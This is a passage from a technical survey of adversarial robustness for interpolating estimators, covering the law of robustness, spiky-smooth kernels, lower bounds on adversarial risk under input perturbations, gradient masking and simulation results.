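Much of the theory on interpolation and robustness nevertheless concerns the maximum slope. Bubeck and Sellke's law of robustness relates it to the number of parameters p. They consider any class of functions that depends smoothly on p parameters of at most polynomial size. If a function in the class fits n noisy labels below the noise level by a fixed margin, then with high probability its slope is at least of order

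√(nd/p),

up to logarithmic factors. The inputs must satisfy isoperimetry, which means that a function with slope L rarely differs from its mean by much more than L/√d. Gaussian inputs with variance 1/d in each coordinate and uniform inputs on the unit sphere have this property.

The proof idea is easiest to see with random labels +1 and −1. By isoperimetry, a fixed function with slope L cannot often be near +1 and also often be near −1. One of the two has probability at most about exp(−d/L²). To fit the labels, the function must take that rare value at roughly half of the training points, so its chance of fitting them all is at most about exp(−nd/L²), ignoring constants. A class with p bounded parameters behaves like a collection of about eᵖ functions, up to logarithms in the exponent. The chance that any of them fits is at most exp(p − nd/L²), which is tiny unless L is at least of order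 √(nd/p).

About n parameters are generally enough to interpolate n labels, but by this law a slope of constant size requires about nd. Bubeck and Sellke compared this prediction with earlier experiments on MNIST, a set of 60,000 images of handwritten digits. Networks trained for robustness began to succeed with between 200,000 and 3 million parameters. If the images' effective dimension d is between 15 and 150, nd is between about 1 and 10 million. Bubeck and Sellke call this comparison highly speculative, because the effective dimension and the noise level are guesses and the experiments measured robust test accuracy rather than slope.

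Later work relaxed several of the assumptions:

- Das, Batra and Srivastava (2024), in *A direct proof of a unified law of robustness*, extended the law to losses for which the conditional mean is the best prediction, including cross-entropy. For K outputs, their bound is smaller by a factor of K.
- Peter (2026), in *Four Extensions of the Universal Law of Robustness*, reduced that factor to √K for squared error and also covered inputs from a Markov chain.
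- Shmalo (2026), in *A law of robustness for two-layer neural networks with arbitrary weights*, removed the limit on the size of the weights for two-layer networks with piecewise-linear activations, at the cost of one logarithmic factor. With three layers the limit is necessary, as Bubeck and Sellke showed by a counterexample.

For kernel interpolators in fixed dimension, the law is nearly uninformative. A kernel interpolant is determined by n weights and the nd coordinates of the training inputs, so p = n(d + 1) and the formula gives a value just below 1 for every n. The law is also nearly uninformative for the network with 20,000 hidden units that Haas and colleagues trained on fifteen points. That network has about 60,000 weights, so the formula gives about 0.02. Extra parameters make a gentle interpolator possible only when the training points are far apart, as they are in high dimension.

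Wu, Huang and Zhang (2022), in *A Law of Robustness beyond Isoperimetry*, proved a bound that covers the crowded case. For inputs in a unit ball and functions with values between −1 and 1, any function whose training error is below the noise level σ² by a fixed margin has a slope of at least order n^(1/d), however many parameters it has. The proof uses the fact that training and test error differ by at most order L/n^(1/d) for functions with slope at most L. Test error on noisy labels is at least σ², so training error can be below σ² by a fixed margin only if L is at least of order n^(1/d).

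This is the published result closest to the derivation above, which gives the same order when the excess risk is a constant fraction of σ². Wu and colleagues assume nothing about the density of the inputs, but their bound does not increase as the excess risk falls, so it does not distinguish consistent interpolators from inconsistent ones. They show that the order n^(1/d) is attainable for evenly spread training points. The constants are so small that, with d = 3, the bound exceeds 1 only after about five billion data points, even with the largest possible margin.

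Neither bound is always stronger, as Peter notes. With d = 10 and a million data points, n^(1/d) is about 4. Ignoring constants and logarithms, the law of robustness then gives the larger bound only for models with fewer than about 630,000 parameters.

Bubeck and Sellke describe the relation between these slope bounds and robust test error as an open problem. *Does Order Matter* (More, Das and colleagues, 2026) approaches it by noting that moving the training inputs by up to r raises the root mean squared training error by at most Lr. An exact interpolator with Lr < σ therefore has a lower error on perturbed training inputs than on perturbed test inputs, where the error is at least σ². The paper again derives a slope of order n^(1/d) from this gap, and a bound that also depends on r for subclasses with small error. But the gap comes from the label noise and is already present at r = 0, so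 the argument does not show how much error the perturbation adds.

### Whether a large slope is a defect

*Optimal estimates for the ℓ^p-Lipschitz constants of deep random ReLU neural networks* (Dirksen, Finke and colleagues, 2025) gives the usual view that a smaller maximum slope should make a network more robust, and notes that several defences against adversarial attacks work much like a penalty on the slope. *Is the Last Layer Sufficient for Uncertainty Quantification?* (Wilson, van der Heide and colleagues, 2026) disagrees. Citing the spiky-smooth interpolators of Haas and colleagues, it argues that a function that predicts well may have a large slope, and that minimising that slope "may be inappropriate".

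For prediction without an adversary, the results above support Wilson and colleagues. In fixed dimension, no interpolator of noisy data can be both accurate and gently sloped. In one dimension, penalizing the average squared slope selects the piecewise-linear interpolant, which is inconsistent. For random inputs, even the smallest possible maximum slope grows like n^(2/d), so a slope in the millions need not indicate a poor fit.

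Their argument is weaker as a claim about robustness, because it rests on how well such functions perform on unperturbed data. An adversary who can reach a steep spike of height σ can still change the prediction by σ. Peter also cites results showing that the slope bound alone does not determine robustness in particular models. Random-feature models remain sensitive to perturbations at every level of overparametrization, while some tangent-kernel models become robust once p is of order nd. Wilson and colleagues propose a different measure, based on how probable the data are under a Gaussian process with the given kernel. This measure assesses the kernel, which describes a distribution of functions, rather than the sensitivity of any one fitted interpolator.

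## What a small perturbation does to a kernel interpolator

We can measure the damage by adding an adversary to the example with a thousand points of pure noise and σ = 1. We use the interpolator with triangular spikes of half-width 0.000001, whose excess risk is about 0.0007. This is the best case for a spiky-smooth interpolant, because its smooth part equals the true function, which is zero.

### Noisy labels within reach

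Suppose an adversary can move each test input by up to r = 0.0001, a tenth of the average gap between training points. The reachable interval is 0.0002 long and contains at least one training point for about 18% of test inputs. In those cases the adversary moves the input onto a training point, where the prediction equals the noisy label and the squared error averages about 1. The adversarial risk is about 0.19, almost 300 times the excess risk.

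Narrower spikes would not help. For spikes of half-width w and a radius well below the average gap, the adversarial risk is roughly

nσ²(2r + 2w/3).

The second term is the excess risk, which vanishes as w shrinks. The first term does not depend on w, because it only measures how often a perturbation can reach a training point.

At larger radii the adversary can choose among several training points and picks the label furthest from zero. With two labels in reach, the larger squared error is 1.64 on average, and with three it is 2.10. The number of training points in reach approximately follows a Poisson distribution with mean 2nr. The worst squared error exceeds u unless every label in reach has a squared error below u, so the adversarial risk is about

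∫₀^∞ [1 − exp(−2nr · P(ξ² > u))] du.

The table gives the results, with approximate values for the straight-line (Laplace) interpolant of the same data in the last column.

| Radius | Training points in reach, on average | Inputs with at least one in reach | Risk with narrow spikes | Risk with straight lines |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0% | 0.0007 | 0.67 |
| 0.0001 | 0.2 | 18% | 0.19 | 0.8 |
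| 0.001 | 2 | 86% | 1.5 | 1.8 |
| 0.01 | 20 | nearly 100% | 4.9 | 4.9 |

Without an adversary, the interpolator with narrow spikes has a risk about 1,000 times lower than the one with straight lines. At a perturbation radius of 0.0001, its risk is only about four times lower. At 0.01, the two interpolators are equally bad because the adversary can reach twenty noisy labels, so the interpolators' values between training points hardly matter.

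Slope predicts risk poorly in these results. The spikes are typically about a thousand times steeper than the straight segments, but their risk is never higher.

### Divergence as the sample grows

Hou and colleagues prove that this kind of risk can grow without limit as the sample grows. Their first theorem on overfitting concerns the minimum-norm interpolant for the neural tangent kernel of a ReLU network. Besides the usual bounds on the density of the inputs, it assumes that the noise is Gaussian and that |f∗| is at most some constant C. The radius rₙ may shrink as n grows, but slowly enough that n rₙᵈ tends to infinity. The average number of training points in reach then also tends to infinity. Under these conditions there is a constant D > 0, which depends only on C, d and σ, such that for all sufficiently large n

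adversarial risk ≥ D log(n rₙᵈ).

The proof uses the ball of radius rₙ around a test input X. With probability at least one half, this ball contains k training points, where k is at least half the expected number. At each of these points the interpolant equals f∗(Xᵢ) + ξᵢ, so its highest and lowest values in the ball differ by at least the range of the k noise values minus 2C. The range of k Gaussian variables grows like σ√(log k), so its square grows like σ² log k, and the 2C term becomes negligible as k grows.

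If the interpolant takes two values in the ball, at least one of them differs from f∗(X) by at least half the gap between them. The adversary can therefore cause a squared error of at least a quarter of the interpolant's squared range over the ball. Averaging over test inputs gives the theorem.

The argument uses only the estimator's values at the training points, not its minimum norm, the tangent kernel or any derivative. Peng and Yang prove a more general lower bound that covers every interpolator.

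The adversarial risk diverges slowly. For pure noise in one dimension with σ = 1 and a radius of 1/√n, it rises from about 7 at a thousand points to about 13 at a million, even though the radius shrinks from 0.032 to 0.001. The best achievable risk for a smooth target tends to zero over the same sequence.

The condition on the radius is more demanding in higher dimensions. With d = 10 and a million data points, the radius has to be about 0.23 before the ball contains one training point on average, which is a large perturbation in a unit cube. The theorem therefore implies little about smaller perturbations of ten-dimensional data at realistic sample sizes.

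### Training for a finite time

The minimum-norm interpolant is the limit of gradient flow as the training time t goes to infinity. The second theorem of Hou and colleagues covers finite times. It gives the same logarithmic lower bound for every

t > n^(1 + 6/d).

By then the trained function is so close to the interpolant everywhere that the two have nearly the same adversarial risk. The time this takes depends on the smallest eigenvalue of the kernel matrix, because gradient flow removes the training error along the corresponding eigenvector last, at a rate of that eigenvalue divided by n. Hou and colleagues show that, for the tangent kernel at any fixed depth and dimension, this eigenvalue is proportional to the distance between the two closest training points.

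Two almost identical inputs give two almost identical rows in the kernel matrix, so the matrix is close to singular and its smallest eigenvalue is close to zero. But the labels can be fitted with separate bumps as wide as q, the smallest distance between inputs. Each bump has a squared norm of order 1/q, which limits how small the eigenvalue can be.

The closest pair is typically about n^(−2/d) apart, so a time somewhat above n^(1 + 2/d) would be enough for a typical sample. The larger exponent covers rare samples with an exceptionally close pair, which also contribute to the expected risk.

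The resulting times can be enormous. For n = 1,000 the threshold is 10²¹ in one dimension and about 63,000 in ten. Hou and colleagues describe the theorem as a precise characterization of when the divergence occurs, but it only gives a time after which divergence is certain. The damage should begin much earlier. According to the earlier theorem for kernels on the sphere, gradient flow already overfits harmfully at times of order n^(2s/d). For the tangent kernel this is n^(1 + 1/d), or about a million for a thousand points in one dimension. At that stage the estimator has fitted a substantial part of the noise at many training points, and an adversary who can reach several of them can already exploit it. (Training that stops earlier still, at a well-chosen time, attains the optimal adversarial rate.)

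### The spiky-smooth kernel under attack

The third theorem applies the same bound to an estimator designed to overfit harmlessly. Hou and colleagues adapt the spiky-smooth kernel of Haas and colleagues, using the tangent kernel as the smooth component. They train with gradient flow and show that for t > n^(1 + 6/d) the adversarial risk is again at least of order log(n rₙᵈ).

Only one new step is needed. Adding a second positive definite matrix to the kernel matrix cannot lower its smallest eigenvalue, so training converges at least as fast as before. The estimator then passes through the noisy labels and the previous argument applies, so it does not matter here that the multiple used for the narrow kernel, n^(−1/5), is too small for consistency in five or more dimensions. A larger multiple would raise the smallest eigenvalue further and leave the lower bound unchanged.

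The spikes appear far sooner than the theorem requires. If the spikes hardly overlap, the narrow kernel, whose multiple is ρ, adds almost exactly ρ to every eigenvalue, and the training error decays over a time of order n/ρ. With the corrected multiple ρ = n^(4/5) and a thousand points in one dimension, n/ρ is about 4. By t = 40, each component of the training residual has shrunk by a factor of at least 20,000. The part of the kernel that makes overfitting harmless on average also makes the estimator fit its noisy labels very quickly.

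Hou and colleagues write in their summary that the spiky estimator has "infinite adversarial risk after a finite training time". This means that the risk diverges as n grows, although it is finite for any fixed sample size. In the running example, the risk is at most about 12, its value when an adversary can move the input anywhere on the interval. With a million points, the maximum is about 25.

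The same lower bound therefore holds for ordinary interpolators, which are inconsistent, and for spiky-smooth ones, which are consistent when properly tuned. Fitting noise harmlessly on average gives no protection once the adversary can reach many training points. When n rₙᵈ is small, as at the radius of 0.0001 in the table, the theorems of Hou and colleagues do not apply, and the spiky-smooth interpolant still has a clear advantage over an ordinary one.

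### Risk over the course of training

Hou and colleagues also computed the adversarial risk of the tangent-kernel estimator at each training time, for radii of 0, 0.02 and 0.05. They used three data sets:

- uniform inputs on the unit interval, with the target sin(2πx) and noise of standard deviation 0.3;
- uniform inputs in the five-dimensional cube, with the sine of 2π times the average coordinate as the target and the same noise;
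- a standard diabetes data set, in which ten measurements such as age, body mass index and blood pressure predict the progression of the disease. They standardized these inputs and projected them onto the unit sphere.

In all three cases the risk fell while the estimator learned the target, then rose as it fitted the noise. The rise was steep in one dimension, but in the five-dimensional and diabetes data the risk levelled off at a higher value. Hou and colleagues take both patterns as confirmation of their lower bound.

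The one-dimensional result fits the theory well. With 400 training points and a radius of 0.05, an adversary has about 40 noisy labels to choose from. By the formula for the running example, the noise alone should produce an adversarial risk of about 0.55, compared with about 0.06 for straight-line interpolation without an adversary. Even here, the risk can't grow forever on a fixed sample, because the estimator converges to the interpolant.

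The five-dimensional result does not test the theorem. At the same sample size and radius, only about one test input in 1,500 has a training point within reach, and it would take roughly 600,000 training points for a test input to have one within reach on average. (Hou and colleagues list sample sizes from 50 to 400 for a variant of this experiment with smoothing.) The adversary can almost never move an input onto a noisy label, so the rise in risk must come mainly from ordinary overfitting, which also affects unperturbed inputs. One would expect a plateau in that case.

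Hou and colleagues also trained an actual ReLU network with one hidden layer of 100,000 units on ten points in one dimension. Its adversarial risk was also U-shaped. At the best stopping time the network approximated the target smoothly, but by the end of training it had sharp peaks exactly at the noisy points. They call these peaks spikes, but a very wide ReLU network joins the labels with almost straight lines, so its peaks should be about as wide as the gaps between the points. The network is vulnerable because it passes through noisy labels, regardless of how wide the peaks are.

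### Random perturbations

Random noise in the inputs does far less damage than an adversary. Suppose we shift each test input in the running example by a random amount of up to 0.01. Apart from small effects at the ends of the interval, the shifted inputs are still uniformly distributed, so the mean squared error stays at about 0.0007. An adversary who can shift each input by up to the same amount raises the error to 4.9, about 7,000 times as large.

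The spikes together cover only 0.2% of the interval, so a random shift lands inside one about once in 500 tries on average. In higher dimensions the probability is much lower. Suppose there are a thousand conical spikes of radius 0.016 in ten dimensions, and a test input has one training point within a distance of 0.5. A random point within 0.5 of that input lands in the spike with a probability of about 10⁻¹⁵.

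Belkin and colleagues suggest that this is why neural networks seem robust to random noise in their inputs while a targeted search easily finds inputs they get wrong.

Another possible explanation does not involve spikes. If a classifier's decision boundary is a flat surface in d dimensions, the shortest way to change its output is to move straight towards the boundary. A random direction has a component of only about 1/√d along that path, so random noise has to be about √d times as large as the adversarial perturbation to reach the boundary. Fawzi, Moosavi-Dezfooli and Frossard (2016), in *Robustness of classifiers*, prove that the same factor holds for curved boundaries, as long as the curvature times the distance to the boundary is at most a small constant divided by d. They also consider an adversary restricted to a random subspace of m dimensions, who needs a perturbation about √(d/m)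 times as large as an unrestricted adversary does. If the subspace has 1% of the dimensions, that factor is only about ten.

This effect disappears in one dimension, where √d = 1, but the spikes in the running example still separate random from adversarial error by a factor of thousands. A spike of radius w also has a boundary of curvature 1/w, so the curvature condition fails unless the input is very close to the spike. In two dimensions, a line in a random direction from a distance δ hits the spike with probability about 2w/(πδ). For w = 0.0001 and δ = 0.01 that is 0.6%, and making the noise larger does not raise the chance of hitting that spike.

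Fawzi and colleagues measured several trained image classifiers, and the results agreed closely with the formula for nearly flat boundaries. This is evidence against narrow spikes as the usual source of adversarial examples in those networks. An image classifier can be robust to random noise and vulnerable to an adversary simply because it has many input dimensions.

### Gradient-guided search

Most practical attacks on neural networks follow the gradient of the error with respect to the input. Such a search usually fails against narrow spikes. In the running example, the interpolator is exactly flat outside the spikes, so a search starting from 99.8% of test inputs has no gradient to follow. The remaining 0.2% already lie inside a spike, where following the gradient leads to the noisy label. At a radius of 0.001, a gradient search would therefore give an estimated adversarial risk of about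 0.002, although the true value is about 1.5.

The slope of a Laplace spike never reaches zero, but it falls off exponentially with distance from the training point. If the smooth part has a slope of 1 and the spike has height 1 and a bandwidth of 0.000001, the spike is steeper than the smooth part only within about 14 bandwidths of the training point. Beyond that, the smooth part mostly determines the gradient, which may point away from the spike.

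Researchers call this kind of failure gradient masking. *Evaluating the Robustness of the "Ensemble Everything Everywhere" Defense* (2024) says it occurs when the local gradient does not usefully align with the direction of the nearest adversarial example. The paper plots the error surface of a defended image classifier, which is extremely "spiky", with many local minima that stop gradient descent. Switching off the defence's random pre-processing made the surface much smoother but left a significant local minimum. That classifier has plenty of gradients, but they mislead the search, whereas an interpolator has almost no gradient between its narrow spikes.

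Robustness scores that sample gradients can fail in the same way. CLEVER measures gradients at random points near an input, estimates the largest local slope from them, and infers how far the input must move before the output can change. Goodfellow (2018), in *Gradient Masking Causes CLEVER to Overestimate Adversarial Perturbation Size*, gives a counterexample that rounds the input to one of 255 levels per unit before passing it to a vulnerable network. The resulting function is a staircase, so its gradient is zero almost everywhere and CLEVER rates it as highly robust. Because CLEVER is only meant for functions with a finite maximum slope, Goodfellow also replaces the jumps with steep ramps. As the ramps get narrower, the chance that any of a fixed number of samples lands on one tends to zero. Narrow spikes create the same problem, even though they aren't designed to hide gradients.

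*On Extensions of CLEVER* (2018) argues that a large number of random samples is likely to escape a region of masked gradients around the input. This is reasonable for the running example, since spikes take up 0.2% of the interval on average within a radius of 0.001, and a thousand samples would include about two with a slope in the thousands or millions. It is not reasonable for the ten-dimensional cones, because finding one would take about 10¹⁵ samples.

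An adversary who knows the training inputs only needs to evaluate the estimator at those within distance r, without using gradients. In the running example, there are two such points on average at r = 0.001. The damage comes from the estimator's values at these points and would be the same if the estimator were discontinuous there, as in kriging with a nugget, where the gradient gives no information about the nearby labels.

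In one dimension, an attacker can search a fine grid instead of relying on that knowledge. Peng and Yang used a dense grid to attack a local polynomial interpolator with singular weights, fitted to 80 points between −2 and 2 with a noise variance of 0.5. At a radius of 0.05 there are again two training points within range on average, so the noisy labels alone should raise the error by about 0.73, roughly 1.5 times the noise variance. The median error in their simulations rose from 0.093 without an attack to 0.827. Ordinary local polynomial regression, which does not interpolate, rose only from 0.072 to 0.158.

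Finding the spikes in the running example with a grid search takes about 2,000 evaluations per test input at r = 0.001. In ten dimensions the number is again on the order of 10¹⁵, so adversarial risk can include errors that an attacker without the training data could not practically find.

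## Whether any interpolator can avoid the cost

Peng and Yang (2026) prove that no interpolator can shape its spikes so that an adversary gains nothing from them. The theorems in the previous section concern particular kernels, but Peng and Yang's lower bound on adversarial risk applies to every estimator that comes within δ of all n labels, including kernel methods and neural networks.

The assumptions are mild. They are the regression model from the first section, with Gaussian noise for the lower bound, and a target of Hölder smoothness β with a fixed bound on its size and derivatives. Peng and Yang determine the minimax rate for this class of estimators, which don't have to be continuous.

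### The rate without interpolation

To find the price of interpolation, we first need the best rate for estimators that don't have to fit the noise. It is the benchmark introduced at the start,

r^(2 min(1, β)) + n^(−2β/(2β + d)).

Peng and Yang (2025) attain this rate with a piecewise polynomial. They divide the cube into cells and fit one polynomial per cell to the nearby data by weighted least squares. The cell width is of order r or n^(−1/(2β + d)), whichever is larger. A ball of radius r then touches only a few cells, so the adversary can choose among only a few polynomials, each accurate throughout its cell. If r is the larger, the cells have to be wider than they would be without an adversary.

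The two terms of the benchmark are equal at the radius

n^(−max(1, β)/(2β + d)).

Below this critical radius, an attack does not change the rate. (The 2026 paper prints min instead of max in this exponent, but the 2025 paper has it right.) For n = 10,000 and d = 1, the critical radius is 0.01 at β = 0.5, 0.046 at β = 1 and 0.019 at β = 3. It rises up to β = 1 because smoother targets change less within the ball. From β = 1 onwards, this change stays of order r while the ordinary error keeps falling, so smaller attacks can change the rate.

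### The lower bound for interpolators

Interpolation adds a third term. Peng and Yang prove that the worst-case adversarial risk of any delta-interpolator is at least a constant times

r^(2 min(1, β)) + n^(−2β/(2β + d)) + ∫ E[ max (|ξᵢ| − δ)₊² ] dx.

The integral is over the cube, and the maximum is over the training points within distance r of x. The subscript + means that negative values count as zero, and the maximum is zero if no training point is within that distance.

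The proof takes only a few lines. Suppose that the true function is zero everywhere, so the labels are pure noise. An estimator within δ of every label then satisfies |f̂(Xᵢ)| ≥ |ξᵢ| − δ at each training point. The adversary moves the test input to the noisiest training point in reach, which gives

sup f̂(x′)² ≥ max (|ξᵢ| − δ)₊².

Averaging over test inputs gives the integral, up to a factor that depends on the lower bound on the density. The other two terms follow from the benchmark for all estimators. Interpolators are a subset of those estimators, so their best guarantee can't be better.

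As in the argument for specific kernels, only the estimator's values at the training points matter, not the width or shape of its spikes.

### Whether the bound needs a special target

The lower bound here uses the zero function, the easiest target in the class, whereas minimax lower bounds often rely on a contrived function that is unusually hard to estimate. Still, a worst-case theorem only guarantees that each interpolator has some bad target, so other targets might be unaffected.

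A small change to the proof removes this possibility for exact interpolators. (This variant is a derivation, not a theorem from the paper.) Let the adversary ignore the noise and move to the nearest training point whenever one lies within distance r. The squared error there is

(f∗(Xᵢ) − f∗(X) + ξᵢ)².

The choice of training point depends only on the inputs, so the noise at that point still has mean zero and variance σ². The cross term vanishes on average, and the expected squared error is σ² plus the square of f∗(Xᵢ) − f∗(X). Therefore

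R_r(f̂) ≥ σ² · P(at least one training point lies within r of X).

This holds for every target function, and the noise does not have to be Gaussian. For the thousand points of pure noise and a radius of 0.0001, the bound is 0.18, close to the actual risk of 0.19 for very narrow spikes. At larger radii, this bound is weaker than Peng and Yang's because it never exceeds σ².

Hou and colleagues remark that the earlier minimax results do not directly imply their divergence theorems, presumably because the minimax results concern one bad target, while the divergence theorems apply to every bounded target.

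### An interpolator that attains the bound

Peng and Yang also show that the lower bound is tight up to constant factors. They start from the piecewise polynomial that is optimal when interpolation is not required and change its values only at the n training points. At each point, they move the prediction towards the label until it is within δ of the label, or equal to it if δ = 0.

These isolated changes have no effect on the excess risk. Under attack, they matter only if a training point is in reach, and the size of the change at Xᵢ is at most

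|ξᵢ| + |f∗(Xᵢ) − f̂(Xᵢ)| − δ,

or zero if this is negative, where f̂ is the piecewise polynomial. The second part is small because the polynomial is accurate near every input. The first part and δ give exactly the integral in the lower bound, so the upper and lower bounds match.

This estimator jumps to the label only at single points, so it has no spikes in the usual sense, but it still has the full extra error under small input perturbations. Peng and Yang intend it as a theoretical tool rather than a practical method. Their continuous interpolators, which return to the polynomial within a small distance τ of each training point, can attain the same rate.

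In their upper bound for these versions, r + τ replaces r, so wide spikes have the same effect as letting the adversary perturb inputs further. Narrowing the spikes removes this effect, but once τ is small enough, narrowing them further can't improve the rate.

### From no extra cost to divergence

For exact interpolation, the size of the extra term depends on nrᵈ, which is proportional to the average number of training points in reach:

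- When nrᵈ tends to zero, the extra term is of order nrᵈ. The adversary rarely reaches a training point, and when one is in reach the squared error is about σ².
- When nrᵈ stays above a positive constant, so does the risk. Convergence therefore fails once r is of order n^(−1/d), the typical spacing between training points.
- When nrᵈ exceeds a sufficiently large multiple of log n, the risk grows like log(nrᵈ), because the adversary can choose the largest of many noise values.

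The multiple of log n in the last case appears to be a limitation of the proof, which requires every ball in the cube to contain many training points simultaneously. The argument of Hou and colleagues requires only that nrᵈ tends to infinity, so logarithmic growth begins earlier. This holds for every exact interpolator because the argument uses only the values at the training points.

The extra term keeps growing because the noise is Gaussian. If the noise were always +1 or −1, the term would level off, because reaching more training points would not let the adversary find larger deviations. With Gaussian noise, the risk eventually exceeds the risk of always predicting zero, which stays bounded because the target is bounded.

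An attack can slow convergence long before it prevents it. For β = 1, the extra term overtakes the rest of the rate at a radius of order

n^(−(4 + d)/(d(2 + d))).

With n = 10,000 and d = 1, this is about 0.0000002. The critical radius without interpolation is 0.046, about 200,000 times larger.

In five or more dimensions, if the target is smooth enough that β > d/(d − 4), the term r² is larger than nrᵈ for all radii below n^(−1/(d − 2)), so an interpolator can have the same rate as the best estimator up to that radius. With d = 10, β = 5 and n = 10,000, this radius is about 0.32, which is large for an attack in a unit cube. Peng and Yang write in their abstract that interpolating estimators must be suboptimal "even under a subtle future X-attack", which is accurate in one or two dimensions but not in this ten-dimensional example.

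### More data can hurt

With a fixed radius, more data puts more noisy labels within the adversary's reach. For pure noise on the unit interval with σ = 1 and r = 0.0001, the lowest adversarial risk an exact interpolator can achieve is as follows.

| Sample size | Training points in reach, on average | Lowest possible adversarial risk |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.2 | 0.19 |
| 10,000 | 2 | 1.5 |
| 100,000 | 20 | 4.9 |
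| 1,000,000 | 200 | 9 |

An interpolator's risk can grow with the sample size when the perturbation radius is fixed, which Peng and Yang call the curse of sample size. In their example, the radius is (n/log n)^(−1/d), and the risk at sample size n is of order log log n. If the sample grows to n² and the radius stays the same, the risk rises to order log n. For the benchmark without interpolation, the risk never increases with more data.

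Their explanation is that interpolating more data tends to produce a spikier function. The number of noisy labels within reach of a perturbation is enough to explain the effect, as the interpolator that changes only isolated points shows. Discarding most of the data and interpolating the rest would avoid the effect, but the result would no longer fit the full sample.

### Higher dimension can help

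In higher dimensions the training points are further apart, so an adversary needs a larger radius to reach them. The table gives these radii for n = 10,000. The middle two columns assume β = 1 and, like the n^(−1/d) column, ignore constants. The last column is exact for uniform inputs and an adversary who may change every coordinate by up to r. In that case the average number of training points within reach is n(2r − r²)ᵈ.

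| Dimension | n^(−1/d), where convergence fails | Start of the extra cost | Critical radius without interpolation | Change per coordinate that puts one training point in reach on average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.0001 | 0.0000002 | 0.05 | 0.00005 |
| 2 | 0.01 | 0.001 | 0.1 | 0.005 |
| 10 | 0.40 | 0.34 | 0.46 | 0.22 |
| 100 | 0.91 | 0.91 | 0.91 | 0.70 |

In one dimension, a perturbation of one ten-thousandth of the input range is enough to prevent convergence, but in a hundred dimensions, an adversary can reach a training point on average only if it can change every coordinate by 70% of its range. Interpolating noisy labels in a hundred dimensions therefore does almost no harm at realistic perturbation sizes, at least through the mechanism in this theorem.

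One limit of this advantage is that high dimension also makes the target hard to learn. For β = 1 and n = 10,000, the standard rate n^(−2β/(2β + d)) is 0.002 in one dimension, 0.22 in ten and 0.83 in a hundred. An interpolator's ability to keep this rate in a hundred dimensions is therefore nearly useless unless the target is extremely smooth.

The theorem is also limited by its assumption that the inputs fill the cube, since measurements such as the pixels of an image usually depend on one another. If the inputs lie on a k-dimensional surface, the number of training points within reach grows like nrᵏ, so k replaces d in the counting argument. A data set with a hundred coordinates but only two degrees of freedom would behave more like the second row of the table than the last.

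### Fitting the labels only approximately

The extra term shrinks if the estimator may miss each label by δ. When a single training point is in reach, the squared deviation that remains averages

2(δ² + σ²) · Q(δ/σ) − 2δσ · φ(δ/σ),

where φ is the standard Gaussian density and Q(t) is the probability that a standard Gaussian variable exceeds t. This equals σ² at δ = 0, about 0.15σ² at δ = σ, 0.012σ² at δ = 2σ and 0.0004σ² at δ = 3σ.

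For any fixed multiple of σ, the order of the extra cost is the same as for exact interpolation, though with a smaller constant. (The proof by Peng and Yang covers only δ below about 0.67σ, but the expression above is positive for every δ.)

If δ grows with n, but more slowly than √(log n), the extra error at r of order n^(−1/d) tends to zero more slowly than any power of n. The proof mistakenly has (δ + σ)² where the integral gives δ² + σ². The correct value is smaller by a power of log n, but the conclusion still holds.

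Once δ exceeds a sufficiently large multiple of √(log n), interpolation no longer affects the rate, and Peng and Yang conclude that mild interpolation does not compromise robustness. Their theorem is correct, but it offers no way to fit the noise safely, because a δ that large hardly requires interpolation at all. For a thousand points with d = 1 and β = 1, their condition for arbitrary radii requires δ to be at least 4.8σ. The chance that any of a thousand Gaussian noise values is that large is about 0.2%. The true function therefore almost always qualifies as a delta-interpolator, and so does an ordinary smooth estimator that is close to it everywhere.

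### What follows for neural networks

Peng and Yang apply their bound to deep neural networks in a corollary. If a network's mean squared training error is at most C²σ²/n, where C is the constant from the exact-interpolation regime, its squared residuals sum to at most C²σ², so it misses no label by more than Cσ. The network is therefore a delta-interpolator with δ = Cσ, and the lower bound applies whatever its architecture. They call optimal robustness "hopeless" for any such network.

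The condition on the training error is very strict. With C = 0.67 and a thousand points, the mean squared error has to be below 0.00045σ², so missing one label by σ is enough to violate it. Peng and Yang cite earlier work in which gradient descent gets the error this low, but a network can fit most of the noise without meeting the condition.

Overfitting much weaker than interpolation already causes damage that doesn't vanish. The argument for this combines existing lemmas and is not a published theorem. Suppose only that the training error is below σ² by a constant fraction. Then, by the lemma of Haas and colleagues on fitted noise, the estimator differs from f∗ by at least a constant multiple of σ at a constant fraction of the training points. This step requires no condition on the norm, so it applies to networks as well as kernels.

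Some of these points may be crowded together. A second lemma in the same paper allows us to discard the crowded ones and keep of order n points that are all at least a small multiple of n^(−1/d) apart. Around each remaining point, draw a ball whose radius is r or half that minimum separation, whichever is smaller. The balls are disjoint, and a test input lands in one of them with a probability of at least a constant times min(nrᵈ, 1). From there, the adversary can move it onto a training point where the estimator is wrong by a multiple of σ. A continuous target hardly changes over such a short distance, so for large n

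adversarial risk ≥ c σ² min(nrᵈ, 1),

where c > 0 depends on how much of the noise the estimator fits. At r of order n^(−1/d), the risk therefore cannot converge even if the estimator removes only half of the noise from its training error.

On the thousand points of pure noise, an estimator that fits only the 124 noisiest labels halves the training error. At r = 0.001, its adversarial risk is about 0.9, compared with 1.5 for an exact interpolator with very narrow spikes.

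The logarithmic growth does not extend to weaker overfitting. An estimator could follow each label only up to a distance of 2σ from the truth. Its training error would be only about 1% of the noise variance, yet its squared error at any training point could not exceed 4σ², however many training points a perturbation could reach.

### Simulations in one dimension

Peng and Yang ran the grid attack from the previous section on six estimators and three smooth target functions, repeating the procedure 100 times. The table gives the median errors for the first function, x³ − x, with 80 training points. The last column gives the integral in the lower bound, computed for this report assuming Gaussian noise of variance 0.5 and an average of two training points within reach.

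| Estimator | No attack | r = 0.05 | Extra term in the theory |
|---|---|---|---|
| Local polynomial | 0.072 | 0.158 | none |
| The same, moved to within 0.91 of each label | 0.072 | 0.203 | 0.07 |
| The same, moved to within 0.30 of each label | 0.072 | 0.489 | 0.39 |
| Local polynomial with singular weights | 0.093 | 0.827 | 0.73 |
| Nearest neighbour | 0.534 | 0.959 | 0.73 |
| Minimum-norm ReLU network | 0.823 | 2.639 | 0.73 |

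The first three estimators are identical except at the training points and have the same error without an attack. Under attack, the errors of the second and third exceed that of the first by 0.05 and 0.33, close to the predicted 0.07 and 0.39. This agreement is closer than the theorem guarantees, since it gives only the order of magnitude.

The last two estimators are already inaccurate without an attack. The network's results also vary so much between repetitions (the standard error under attack is 2.155) that its median provides little evidence for or against the theory.

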